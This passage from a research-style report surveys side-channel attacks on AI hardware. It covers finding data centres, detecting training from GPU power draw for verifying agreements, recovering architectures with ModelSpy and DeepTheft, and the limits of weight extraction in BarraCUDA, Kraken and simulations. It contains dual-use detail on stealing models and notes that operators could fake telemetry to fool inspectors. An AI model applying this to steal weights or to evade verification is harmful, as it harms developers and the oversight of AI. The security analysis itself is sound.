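Much of what the government knows about emission security remains secret. Jaikaran and Benson had to rely on unclassified and declassified documents and academic papers, and they report that the technical specifications for controlling emanations are not public. IEEE says the same of most emission limits and test procedures. An AI company without access to classified standards can learn the principles from public sources, but not the thresholds the government uses to judge whether a machine is safe.

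It is also unclear how far the government follows its own policy. Jaikaran and Benson found no information about a uniform approach across federal agencies. The Defense and Energy departments both mention TEMPEST in their rules, but Jaikaran and Benson could not establish how widely the departments had adopted protective measures or whether they were checking compliance. The programme seems to have concentrated on cipher and communications equipment, with less attention to ordinary computers. Yet even the federal standard for cryptographic modules, which mentioned TEMPEST in its 2001 version, did not mention it in the 2019 version. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes one for following national emission policies, but CSF Tools' *PE-19(1): National Emissions Policies and Procedures* shows that it belongs to none of the baselines, the standard sets of controls from which agencies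 start.

The relevant rules may be classified, so their absence from public documents does not prove neglect. The December 2025 checklist shows that at least some inspection continues.

Jaikaran and Benson suggest that the move to cloud computing brought several TEMPEST defences as a side benefit, because data centres run many machines at once, which hide one another's signals, and because the buildings are hardened and stand at a distance from outsiders. This is plausible, but they cite no measurements. Their argument also addresses only eavesdropping from outside, and does little to rule out a sensor that an insider or supplier has placed next to the machine. They add that equipment for detecting emanations is easy to buy, but that much less is known about how much skill an attack takes and how well laboratory demonstrations carry over to real conditions.

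Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown attached the memorandum to a letter of 4 March 2026 asking GAO for a new investigation. They want to know how large the threat is to the government, companies and the public, how well the government's defences work, and what more it could safely publish. They also ask whether makers of phones and computers could add countermeasures, at what cost, and whether the law should require them to. The letter does not mention AI, but it warns that adversaries could use these methods to steal "strategically-important technologies from U.S. companies", a description that would fit model weights. GAO does not appear to have published a new review since.

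## What emissions reveal about location, activity and model structure

### Location

Unlike the crew of a mobile radar, the operator of a large AI data centre has little chance of hiding its location. Epoch AI, a group that tracks the industry, describes warehouses of chips that draw as much power as small cities on its web page *AI data centers*. It also publishes a database of the largest sites, last updated on 23 November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group finds sites through news and satellite images, then estimates their computing capacity with the help of permits and company disclosures.

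*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, which can run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. These sites stand out because large cooling towers are unusual beside a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 GPUs can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 GPUs fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also ambiguous, since a steady 10-megawatt load could be a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single analysis of public data and assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site.

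Radio emissions might therefore help to find small or hidden sites. They might also help to tell AI data centres from other data centres, which satellite images are unlikely to do, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). But people who write about finding undeclared data centres have paid little attention to radio emissions. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) mentions electromagnetic signatures in general but singles out infrared imaging, which picks up heat. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, two include signals intelligence or hacking, and one, by Scher and Thiergart, includes geophysical sensing to look for underground construction.

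Nobody appears to have published a test of finding an AI data centre by its radio emissions. The longest published range for reading a GPU's computation is about 6 metres, or a little over 10 in a preliminary trial. A searcher who gets that close already suspects the building. A searcher might notice a GPU from further away without being able to read its signal, but would then have to tell an AI server from a gaming computer with a similar chip. For large sites, the emissions add almost nothing to what is already public. The beacon lesson's last premise, that acting on the emission costs less than the alternatives, fails here because a satellite image is cheaper.

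### Activity

The best evidence about activity comes from research on how inspectors could verify an international agreement to limit AI training. They would need to check what a company's GPUs are doing without relying on the company's word. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering seventeen open language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

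Training stands out because, unlike inference, it requires the GPU to update the weights after working out how they should change. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the GPU to spend this step mostly moving data to and from memory, which takes less power than calculating. The update therefore produces a brief, deep dip in the current. Spotting the dip doesn't require much detail, since the software did nearly as well with only one in every 256 measurements.

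Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector that modelled only permitted work, here idling and inference, and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches of recording that contained training. When run continuously, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, though a rate estimated from a single alarm is very uncertain.

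Both experiments measured the current of an individual GPU, which requires access to the server. An observer at the edge of the site would see the combined draw of thousands of machines. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for training in that combined draw, where one dominant job runs alongside smaller ones. Its power traces come from a mathematical model, so we can't judge from them how well the method would work with a real meter.

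Inference has its own recognisable pattern. Users' requests often arrive in bursts, and *AI Load Dynamics* (2025), a power-engineering paper, shows that a GPU's current jumps when a request begins and drops when the load falls. A recording of one GPU's current can therefore show when people are using a model, and roughly how heavily.

The signal can also reveal how long the model's answers are. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one complete pass through the model. Horvath and colleagues recorded the radio signal of an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, from no more than a metre away while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. Each pass showed up as a separate block, so they could count the tokens, which ranged from one to five. The blocks also grew longer, though not proportionally, with the batch size, which is the number of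 requests that the GPU processes together. This relationship depends on the software and the GPU, so an eavesdropper would probably need to study a similar setup before estimating the batch size. Neither the token count nor the batch size reveals what anyone wrote. The same experiments also found faint leakage from the weights.

### Words and prompts

Reading the words themselves takes a much better signal. In October 2026, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues reported doing this in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, with the same Llama model running on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. The model ran on its CPU rather than a GPU, and they recorded the electromagnetic signal from right beside the chip.

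Before a language model picks its next token, it condenses the preceding text into a list of numbers called the hidden state. In Llama 3.2 1B, this list contains 2,048 numbers. The model then multiplies the hidden state by a large table of weights to score each of its 128,256 possible tokens. This multiplication leaks information because the numbers passing through the processor differ from one token to another.

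Alhalawani and colleagues collected 120,750 recordings of the model producing 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression". Software trained on most of these recordings identified the word in the rest with 97.2% accuracy. With only 250 training recordings per word, accuracy was still 89%.

The results were much weaker for words that were new to the software. A second version estimated the hidden state and used it to rank every token in the model's vocabulary. For 25 new words, the correct token ranked in the top 100 in 67% of cases but never in the top five. A list of 100 candidates out of 128,256 is far from a transcript, but it is still a leak because the candidates may show that the user is discussing an illness.

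The prompt results are also weaker than they sound. Another program reconstructed the user's request from the estimated hidden state and got the sensitive word right in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. But every request told the model to say "hello" followed by that word, and the attack recorded emissions while the model was producing it, so most of the information in the prompt was also in the output. Real prompts are longer and more varied, and the model rarely repeats them, so recovering one would probably be much harder.

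The researchers also made the attack easier by fixing the processor's clock speed and using an electrical signal from the computer to mark where the relevant calculation began. They acknowledge that a real attacker would face changing clock speeds and differences between recording sessions. They leave GPUs, which run faster and do more at once, to future work. Their suggested defences are shielding, performing the multiplications in random order, and masking the hidden state and the table of weights.

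### How memory traffic reveals layers

In 2022, two studies made large advances in reading a model's structure from a GPU's emissions. Maia and colleagues recorded the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable, using a sensor that had to sit within millimetres of the cable. *DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reports that they recovered the full architectures of 64 large networks. Then, in *CLAIRVOYANCE*, Liang, Zhan and colleagues picked up a radio signal from a GPU several metres away, even with a wall in between. After first studying the same kind of GPU, they could recognise the types of layers in image-recognition networks and estimate some of their settings.

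The radio signal starts with parts of the GPU that switch at a regular rate, such as the clock that keeps its memory in step. These parts give off a fairly steady tone. Earlier work by Zhan and colleagues had found that reading from and writing to memory changes the strength of the tone, and Liang and colleagues confirmed it. AM radio works in the same way: the station sends a steady wave, and the music varies its strength. In simplified form,

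received signal = steady tone × memory activity.

Each type of layer uses memory in its own way. If one layer reads and writes heavily for eight milliseconds and the next does light work for two, the tone will be strong for eight milliseconds and then weak for two. The pattern within each stretch suggests the type of layer, and the length of the stretch gives clues about the layer's size.

This mechanism also explains why emissions can reveal a model's architecture without revealing its weights. Running a layer with a million weights requires fetching a million numbers from memory, whatever their values, so the amount and timing of the traffic can reveal the layer's size but almost nothing about the values.

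### ModelSpy

*Peering Inside the Black-Box*, which Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, is the most extensive test of this leak so far. Its attack, ModelSpy, is designed to reconstruct the full list of layers and their settings for a previously unseen network, using a recording averaging 0.12 seconds. The receiving equipment fits in a backpack.

The researchers tested five consumer GPUs from Nvidia's RTX 30 and 40 series, with between 8 and 16 gigabytes of memory. The networks had 2 to 152 layers and included well-known image-recognition designs, variants of the language model BERT, and random combinations of layers. Of the study's 141,000 inference trials, 115,000 did not involve a radio. In these, the researchers logged memory activity from inside their own GPUs, which was an easy way to train the reconstruction software to recognize different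 layers. The other 26,000 trials were radio recordings. Half of these also helped train the software, and the other half tested it on 260 architectures not used in training.

ModelSpy assigned the right layer type to 97.6% of the moments in the test recordings. This measure of accuracy gives long layers more weight than short ones. In a network with one layer that runs for 95 milliseconds and five that run for one millisecond each, software that recognised only the long layer would score 95%, despite getting the other five wrong.

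Xiao and colleagues also measured the errors in the reconstructed list by counting the layers that would have to be added, removed or replaced to correct it, then dividing by the true number of layers. The average was 0.14, or about one correction for every seven layers. Variants of AlexNet, an early and fairly simple image network, needed about one correction per 22 layers, while those of the much deeper ResNet-101 needed one per five. The software from the 2022 magnetic study averaged 0.49 when retrained on the same team's radio recordings. ModelSpy is a large improvement, but an attacker would still have to fix a number of mistakes in a deep network.

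The software estimated the layers' settings, such as the size of an image filter, with 94.0% accuracy. It was least accurate, at 78.3%, on LSTMs, an older design for processing sequences. Each LSTM layer consists of many very short operations that are hard to tell apart.

These overall results come from a receiver one metre away. To test longer distances, the researchers used one GPU model and 100 networks. At five metres, accuracy was at least 86.7% for layers and 81.7% for settings. They describe the attack as effective up to six metres. At seven metres, layer accuracy fell to 42.3%. Walls mattered less than distance, and layer accuracy stayed above 90% behind wood, glass and concrete.

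The attacker also benefits from knowing the victim's hardware. When Xiao and colleagues trained the software on one GPU and tested it on another from the same series, it labelled 91.6% of moments correctly for the 30 series and 85.5% for the 40 series. When they trained it on one series and tested it on the other, accuracy averaged 70.5%. Accuracy also fell, to as low as 66.9%, when they trained the software on networks running on one common AI programming library and the victim used another, but training on both libraries fixed this.

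Xiao and colleagues did not try to recover weights with ModelSpy. They acknowledge that the attack works poorly on layer types and settings missing from its training data. Large language models usually run on several GPUs at once, each with its own signal, and the researchers leave this case to future work. Some of the models' structure is visible in signals that they label as coming from Llama and ChatGPT, but they don't report reconstructing either model.

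One suggested defence is to jam the signal with radio noise. A busy Wi-Fi access point one metre from the computer reduced layer accuracy by nearly nine percentage points, but had little effect at two metres. The leak covers a wide range of frequencies (partly because manufacturers already vary the clock to reduce interference), so jamming all of it could disrupt Wi-Fi. The other suggested defence is to run dummy models on the same GPU to make the recording harder to interpret, but this slows down the real model and costs money.

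### Power readings that come from software

Some power side-channel attacks use only software. Processors and GPUs contain sensors that report power, energy use or temperature to software so that operators can manage heat and electricity. An attacker who can run a program on the same machine may be able to read these reports remotely.

Gao and colleagues used this route in DeepTheft. Intel's processors report their energy use, and ordinary users lost access to the readings after earlier attacks. But programs inside Docker containers, a common way for cloud companies to keep customers' software apart, could still see them. Gao and colleagues told Docker's security team, which acknowledged the problem and planned a fix. They tested their software on 1,152 architectures it had not encountered before. It recovered the layers with 99.75% accuracy, by a measure based on the same kind of corrections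 as ModelSpy's, and did about as well on the settings. A clean reading from inside the machine seems to give a much better reconstruction than a radio signal from across the room, though the comparison isn't exact because DeepTheft targeted ordinary processors and different networks.

Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, did something similar on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU. Cloud companies can divide such a GPU among several customers, but its power and temperature sensors cover the whole chip, so one customer's readings change with another customer's work. *Energon* covered eight publicly available language models from four families and identified the right family 89% of the time on average. In the two families with more than one model, it then told the variants apart without error.

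Energon's task was easier than DeepTheft's or ModelSpy's because it only had to pick a model from a short list of known ones. It could not have worked out the layers of an unfamiliar design. Nvidia responded that operators should disable these readings in security-sensitive settings. Chaudhuri and colleagues also recommend restricting them to administrators.

In both attacks, the information left the machine as ordinary data, so a metal enclosure would not have stopped either one. Restricting who can read the sensors blocks this route with little effort. It doesn't stop an attacker from using a radio receiver or a sensor on a cable, so a company that wants to protect its models has to defend against those as well.

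Inspectors face the opposite problem. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used a GPU's own reports to look for training. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator controls the software that delivers those reports, and could fake them or replay old ones. Readings from an inspector's own sensor on the power supply are harder to fake, but someone has to install and guard the sensor.

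### What a leaked architecture is worth

Knowing a model's architecture helps an attacker fool it. Small changes to an image, often too slight for people to notice, can make a network misclassify it. An attacker without access to the network can develop such changes on a stand-in model and hope they also work on the target. Xiao and colleagues trained stand-ins with architectures that ModelSpy had reconstructed. Attacks developed on these stand-ins fooled image classifiers about 20 percentage points more often than attacks developed with a mix of common architectures, and nearly as often as attacks developed with the target's exact architecture.

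Knowing a model's structure also helps an attacker steal its weights, since the known extraction methods depend on that knowledge. Gao and colleagues therefore call their attack a stepping stone to weight theft.

Many developers use a published architecture and lose almost nothing if someone identifies it. A developer with a secret architecture has more to lose, and can't make it secret again once it leaks. Designing a good architecture takes skilled people and many expensive experiments, and a rival who learned the result could skip some of that work. Knowing the number and size of the layers would also help the rival estimate what the model costs to run.

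ModelSpy's limitations give such a developer some protection. The attack works best on familiar types of layers in new combinations, but the most valuable secret may be a type of layer that nobody else uses. A recording could still reveal that something unusual is there and how long it takes to run. It would also show how many ordinary layers surround it.

None of this gives the thief a working model. Xiao and colleagues rebuilt four image networks from their radio signals, and the copies came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy. But they trained the copies from scratch, using the same data and training settings as the originals. That is easy with CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small images. To copy a leading language model this way, a thief would need its training data or equally good data, and the computing power and expertise to train the copy.

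A list of a model's layers and settings fits on a few pages, while 100 billion weights stored at 16 bits each take up 200 gigabytes. An architecture recovered without the weights can't be used to answer questions.

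## What emissions have revealed about model weights

Researchers have been recovering weights from emissions since 2018, but they have never recovered a whole large model. They have rebuilt small networks on very simple chips and recovered the first layers of networks on small GPUs. They have also ranked the correct value at or near the top of a list of candidates for three weights of a language model on a gaming GPU. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from an edge device, such as a drone or smart camera that runs a model on its own chip.

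Nearly all of this work uses the correlation method to test guesses about the running sum inside a neuron, which the chip builds up one product at a time:

new sum = old sum + weight × input.

The attacker needs the old sum to predict the new sum for each guess at the weight. The old sum depends on the earlier weights, so the attacker has to recover the weights in order. The attacker also has to work through the layers in order, because the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

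Recovery of a model's weights can be exact or approximate, because a model, unlike a cryptographic key, may still work when its weights are slightly wrong. Published results mix the two kinds of recovery, and the difference between them is important.

### Microcontrollers

A microcontroller is a small, cheap computer on a single chip, used in devices like fitness trackers and smart home products. It does one multiplication at a time, so little else on the chip changes while it processes each weight.

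*CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) introduced weight extraction by correlation. It gave a realistic example of a victim: laboratories that test the security of payment systems train neural networks for this work and keep them secret. The researchers ran small networks on two unprotected microcontrollers, an 8-bit AVR and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. They assumed that the attacker could feed in known inputs and measure the chip, but did not know the architecture. From the measurements they worked out the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, the fixed function that each neuron applies to its sum, and finally the weights.

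Batina and colleagues recovered a model's weights to a precision of 0.01. The final version of their paper, *CSI NN* (2019), used electromagnetic measurements from an opened chip, with 1,000 traces for each test of a weight. The limited precision kept the search small. If all weights lie between −5 and 5, steps of 0.01 leave about 1,000 candidates for each weight, whereas a 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion values. They also noticed that a failed attack on a model can still be useful, because the wrong answer is often close to the right one.

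Seven years later, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, recovered every bit of a 32-bit weight from a similar chip, an ARM Cortex-M4. They used a profiled attack, first studying the chip while it ran weights they knew. They recorded 50,000 traces with 500 random sets of weights and built a statistical model of how the power draw varied with the result of a multiplication. Then they loaded a network with fixed weights onto the chip and tried to recover one of them, running the attack 100 times on different selections of traces. They got all 32 bits right in 99% of the runs with 171 traces, and in every run with 263 or more.

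The hardest wrong answers to rule out were a half, a quarter and a sixteenth of the true weight, 1.43, rather than the numbers nearest to it. Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation that keeps the digits and the exponent separate. Halving a number changes only the exponent, so most of the bits stay the same and the power draw changes little.

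Fillo and colleagues needed only a few hundred traces, but their target was about as easy as possible. The network had only 67 weights, and they attacked the first one. The chip's first arithmetic operation multiplies that weight by an input the attacker chooses. They also attacked the same physical board they had studied. They leave deeper layers and other devices to future work, so the result is good evidence that a 32-bit weight can be recovered exactly, but little evidence of how often this would work elsewhere.

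### Small GPUs

After 2019, other groups attacked networks on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. In a 2024 survey, Horváth and colleagues found that most weight-extraction studies had demonstrated their method on a single three-by-three filter, which has nine weights. The best results came from binary networks, in which each weight has only two possible values, and one attack recovered every weight correctly.

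A GPU is a harder target than either kind of chip because it runs hundreds of calculations at once, and the moment when it handles a given weight varies between runs. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were the first to recover weights from a GPU through a physical side channel, in *BarraCUDA* (2023, presented at USENIX Security 2025). They attacked two Nvidia boards for robots and cameras, the Jetson Nano, which has 128 general-purpose cores, and the Jetson Orin Nano, which has 1,024.

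The attacker in these experiments has full physical control of the device. The researchers opened the boards, measured the electromagnetic field at close range, and assumed the attacker has a second, identical board for practice. The attacker also knows the architecture and the inputs, and on the Orin Nano must be able to choose those inputs. These assumptions are reasonable for a product that anyone can buy and take apart.

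The target was a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network with millions of weights, which the researchers had filled with random values instead of training. They report recovering 9,564 parameters (weights and biases) from the first two layers on the Jetson Nano, with at most 20 million traces, and 316 from the first layer on the Orin Nano, with at most 3 million. Both counts are less than 1% of the network. Even these counts are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, where the researchers describe extracting "a kernel", a single small filter. When Qaiss and colleagues later reproduced the experiment in simulation, they counted 864 weights in the first layer and 288 in the second.

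The measurements for the Jetson Nano took ten days. After preparing the traces, Horvath and colleagues could extract one weight every six minutes. At that speed, extracting a million weights would take more than eleven years on one machine, though many machines could share the work. The researchers say they lacked the computing resources to extract the whole network, but that a well-funded company or state would have enough.

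On the Orin Nano, the attack stopped at the second layer because there were too many guesses to test. The board stored the weights as 8-bit whole numbers, each with 256 possible values. In the first layer, each step of the running sum involved one weight, so the attacker had 256 guesses to test. In deeper layers, the chip added four products in one step and stored only the result. The attacker had to guess four weights together, which gave 256⁴ combinations, or about 4.3 billion.

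On these boards, the GPU's parallel work hid the signal of any single weight less than expected. When the researchers had the Orin Nano process 16 inputs at a time instead of one, the number of parallel tasks in the first layer rose from 512 to 7,232, but the number of traces needed rose only from about 300,000 to about 500,000. A small GPU can't run all those tasks at once, so it mostly works through them in turn, which makes the run longer but adds little noise at any given moment.

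Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to follow its guidelines on preventing physical access. The researchers mention the usual cryptographic defences, such as shuffling and masking, which would slow the model down.

In *Kraken* (2026), largely the same team attacked the Orin Nano again, this time targeting its tensor cores, the specialised matrix-multiplication units that large models rely on. They again measured an opened board at close range and knew the architecture and inputs. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network but did not recover the second layer.

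Recovering a weight took on the order of 100,000 traces on average. By combining several signals that depended on the same weight, the researchers recovered one weight with little more than 10,000. They contrast their average with the "millions" of traces that the earlier attack needed, but *BarraCUDA* itself reports an average of about 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same board, and millions only as a maximum. The improvement is probably real, since the chip ran at a higher clock speed and did more in parallel, but it may be smaller than the comparison suggests.

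As in the earlier work, the attacker could choose inputs so that the result depended on one weight at a time, which made the search manageable. Without control of the inputs, the attacker would have to search for four unknown weights together, which Horvath and colleagues expect would take more traces and more computing.

### One metre away, through glass

All the results described so far required a sensor next to an exposed chip or wired to its power supply. *Kraken* also contains the only published attempt to recover weights of a language model from a distance, using an antenna one metre away on the other side of a pane of glass. The target was the same unmodified RTX 4090 whose signal revealed the number of tokens, this time running Llama 3.2 1B, which has roughly a billion weights.

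The team first checked whether the weights affected the signal at all by comparing runs in which one weight stayed the same with runs in which it changed at random. They found a statistically clear difference after 300,000 traces. This shows only that some information about the weight leaks, and an attacker would still have to work out its value.

To test that, the researchers assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights and tried to find the eighth, once in each of three tables of weights in the model's first layer. By excluding values that are very unlikely in this layer, they narrowed each weight to 5,106 candidates. They ran the model on 4,000 inputs, 500 times each, for 2 million traces. If the noise is random, averaging 500 repeats improves the signal-to-noise ratio by about 27 dB.

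The attack's top guess was correct in one of the three tables. In the other two, the correct value ranked fifth and twelfth. A random ordering would put it at around 2,550th place on average, so the signal carried information about all three weights. The paper presents these cases as examples and doesn't report how often the attack would work over a larger sample of weights.

Knowing the other seven weights matters even more than the distance. The GPU adds up eight products before it stores a result. If the attacker doesn't know the other seven weights, their combined contribution can take any of up to 4.3 billion values, and the number of possibilities to test for a single weight rises from about 5,000 to about 20 trillion. Horvath and colleagues regard this as feasible for someone with enough computing power, but only if the attacker can hold the other seven weights' contribution constant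 while varying one input. That is very difficult in a language model, because the model converts each word into a fixed list of numbers, so an attacker who can choose the words can't choose the numbers freely.

A thief might not need to steal every weight, because many developers adapt public models with a method called LoRA, which trains a comparatively small set of additional weights. Someone who has downloaded the public model would need to steal only those additional weights. This is the best argument for taking such a faint signal seriously. However, the experiment did not target LoRA weights, and even a small set contains far more than three weights.

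Within the room, the team got better results from 1 million traces at 25 centimetres, without the glass, than from 2 million at one metre. They conclude that the leak at a distance is real but exploiting it is "not yet practical".

### From single weights to whole networks

These experiments measured how hard it is to recover some of a network's weights, mostly in the first layer. The researchers generally assumed that the remaining weights would be about as hard to recover. *BarraCUDA*, for example, predicted that attacking deeper layers would not take more traces. If so, stealing a whole network would be slow but straightforward, since the attacker could repeat one procedure many times on the same recordings.

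In 2026, Qaiss and colleagues tested this assumption in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*. Batina, a co-author, worked on all three main attacks above, and co-authors Horvath and Yarom worked on the two GPU attacks. They are questioning their own line of research, so they have no obvious reason to make weight extraction look harder than it is.

They replaced the measurements with a simulation. A computer ran a network on many images, recorded every running sum, and gave the simulated attacker the exact number of bits that changed at each step, with no noise or timing uncertainty. The attacker also knew the architecture. No real sensor could measure this precisely. If the attack fails even with perfect measurements, the cause must lie in the network's arithmetic or in the method of guessing.

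The results below show how many traces the attacker needed. For the networks, an attack counted as successful when the copy classified images as accurately as the original, even if some of its weights were wrong. Qaiss and colleagues treat the attack on the cipher AES as having one layer, because it recovers the key from the cipher's first step.

| Target | Layers | Size of the secret | Noise-free traces needed |
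|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1 | 16 bytes | fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | about 550,000 weights | about 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million weights | about 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million weights | more than 200,000 |

The attacker needed 20,000 traces for the image classifier VGG-11, but 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18, a classifier of about the same size, and that attempt cost more than $5,000 in computing. The difference seems to come from depth. Within VGG-11, the attacker needed 500 traces to approximate the second layer well, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

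Qaiss and colleagues describe this growth as exponential in the number of layers. Three image classifiers are too few to establish the rate, and other kinds of network could behave differently. But the results are strong evidence that deep layers are harder than shallow ones.

Exact recovery was harder still. Even with 150,000 noise-free traces, the attacker got some weights of the eight-layer network wrong. An eavesdropper who receives a chip's signal perfectly may be unable to read the model, whereas a missile that receives a radar's signal clearly can find the radar.

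### Rounding

One cause of the difficulty is rounding. A 16-bit floating-point number, a common format for running models, holds only about three significant decimal digits. Neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.001 apart between 1 and 2, and about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16. When a result falls between two of these numbers, the chip rounds it to the nearer one.

Suppose the running sum is 8, the next input is 1, and the attacker wants to know whether the weight is 0.5 or the next number up, which is about 0.5005. The new sum should be 8.5 in the first case and about 8.5005 in the second. But the format has no number between 8.5 and about 8.508, so the chip stores 8.5 both times. Both weights produce the same bits and the same bit flips, so the attacker can't tell them apart from the trace, however good the sensor is.

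Other inputs may still separate the two candidates. The attacker fails only if both candidates give the same predicted signal for every input in the recording. This becomes more likely as the sum gets longer, because the running sum tends to grow while each new product stays about the same size. Qaiss and colleagues found that, for the second weight in a sum, the true weight and the closest alternative gave the same result for about half of the inputs, and that this proportion approached 100% towards the end of long sums. A sum can involve 1,152 weights in the eight-layer network and up to 4,608 in VGG-11 and ResNet-18.

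Cipher designers work hard to avoid such ambiguity. A cipher operates on whole numbers or strings of bits without rounding, and mixes them so thoroughly that a small change in the key changes many bits of the result. A wrong guess about the key therefore gives very different predictions and soon stands out, whereas a slightly wrong guess about a weight gives only slightly wrong predictions, and rounding may remove even that difference.

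### Falling variety

The other cause is that data become less varied as they pass through a network. The correlation method compares how the signal changes from one input to another, so it needs inputs that differ. The attacker can directly vary only the first layer's inputs, because the network computes the inputs to deeper layers.

The eight-layer classifier turns 3,072 numbers describing a small colour picture into scores for ten types of object, so it must discard most of what distinguishes one picture of a cat from another. Many networks also replace negative numbers with zero between layers. Suppose a weight in a deep layer receives the inputs 0, 0, 0 and 0.5 in four traces. Multiplying the weight by zero gives zero whatever its value, which leaves the running sum unchanged, so only the fourth trace contains information about the weight. If the input is always zero, no number of traces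 will reveal anything about it. Ciphers, by contrast, are designed to make data look as random as possible.

Training affects this variety, so networks with random weights are a poor substitute for real ones. Qaiss and colleagues gave the eight-layer network two different sets of random weights and simulated 10,000 traces of each. With one set, the numbers grew from layer to layer until they exceeded the 16-bit format's maximum, and with the other, they shrank towards zero. In both cases, the attacker got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards. The trained network leaked weights from much deeper layers. The random weights used in earlier studies would therefore have made the attack on deep layers look harder than it is, even if they made it look easier elsewhere.

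### Adding realistic noise

The attack on the eight-layer network still worked with a little noise, but it took around a hundred times as many traces as without noise. When the noise typically varied by the equivalent of four bit flips, the attacker needed about 200,000 traces to make a working copy. At eight bit flips the attacker needed 400,000 traces, and at sixteen, 800,000 were not enough.

Real chips are far noisier than that. To find a realistic noise level, Qaiss and colleagues recreated the BarraCUDA experiment in their simulation, with 12.24 million traces, and raised the noise until their results matched those the BarraCUDA team had reported to them. The results matched when the noise was equivalent to about 850 bit flips, while the running sum that the attacker wants to read has only 16 bits.

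At that level, the simulated attack got 85.76% of the weights in the first layer exactly right and 76.39% in the second. But it copied the favourable conditions of the original experiment. The weights were random, and the attacker received the correct value of every earlier weight before guessing the next, so one mistake could not cause another.

The researchers then kept the noise and number of traces the same, but used a trained EfficientNet-B0 and realistic images, and made the attacker rely on its own earlier guesses. Accuracy fell to 33.9% in the first layer (about 293 of 864 weights) and 1.74% in the second (5 of 288). They changed several conditions at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the fall. The eight-layer network gave a similar result, with 38.3% of its first-layer weights correct.

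The noise level is an estimate from one laboratory set-up, because the published BarraCUDA data don't allow a direct calculation. Better equipment could reduce the noise. But Qaiss and colleagues found that a full extraction would fail even at noise levels well below their estimate. They doubt that better sensors and more traces alone will be enough, and think new attack methods are necessary. Their simulations cover one family of methods and can't rule out a better one, but they give reason to doubt that the existing attacks could steal a deep network.

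### Why a rough copy may be enough

In the noise-free simulation, 5,000 traces produced a copy of the eight-layer network with 84.45% accuracy, about the same as the original. Even 150,000 traces did not recover all of the original's weights exactly.

The same features that hinder exact recovery make an approximate copy easier. If rounding hides the difference between two candidate weights, choosing the wrong one usually has little effect on the model's answers. In one test, the researchers changed a weight to the next available number and followed the running sum. Within a few more additions, rounding had removed the error in more than 80% of cases. Replacing negative numbers with zero removes other errors. For example, if the correct result is −2 and the copy gets −1.9, both become 0. A weight whose input is always zero can't be recovered, but it also has no effect. The attacker got many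 such weights wrong in one of the last layers of VGG-11, and the copy still matched the original's accuracy of 92.78%.

In their 2024 survey, Horváth and colleagues had seen much less chance of a successful theft, because even very small errors could ruin a copy. In their simulation of MobileNet, a compact image network, the copied weights needed a correlation of more than 0.9994 with the originals (1 would be a perfect match) to keep the copy's accuracy above 77.8%. They judged that existing attacks could not achieve this.

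The two studies disagree largely because they tested different errors. The survey added random noise to the weights. Qaiss and colleagues used the errors that a correlation attack makes without noise, which tend to come from mistaking one weight for another that behaves almost identically. Those errors better represent a perfect measurement, but an attacker with a noisy signal would probably also make larger and more arbitrary mistakes, so the survey's warning may still apply to real attacks.

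An attacker who recovers only the first few layers accurately can keep them and train the rest. In the noise-free simulations, this took substantially less training data than training the whole network from scratch, and the resulting copies were more useful for designing images that cause errors in the original. The attacker still needs suitable training data and computing power, and the early layers must be nearly right, which the attack failed to achieve at the estimated noise level.

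These simulations used only 16-bit floating-point weights, while the attack on the Orin Nano's tensor cores recovered 8-bit whole numbers. Adding whole numbers requires no rounding if there is enough room for the total. Qaiss and colleagues accept that models using such arithmetic may be easier to attack, but they did not test any. Shorter formats also leave fewer candidates, 256 for an 8-bit weight compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit one. According to the survey, even 8-bit floating-point weights should make attacks more efficient for this reason. The falling variety of the data would probably remain an obstacle, because it results from how the network processes its inputs, not from the number format.

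## How far the laboratory results reach towards a frontier data centre

Researchers have recovered weights from microcontrollers and small GPUs, and have detected faint signs of weights in the radio signal from one gaming GPU. By contrast, companies develop and run frontier models, the most capable of their time, on clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS. Companies publish little about how they divide a model among those chips or combine customers' requests, so parts of the comparison with laboratory results rest on how such services generally work, not on measurements.

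### Size and depth

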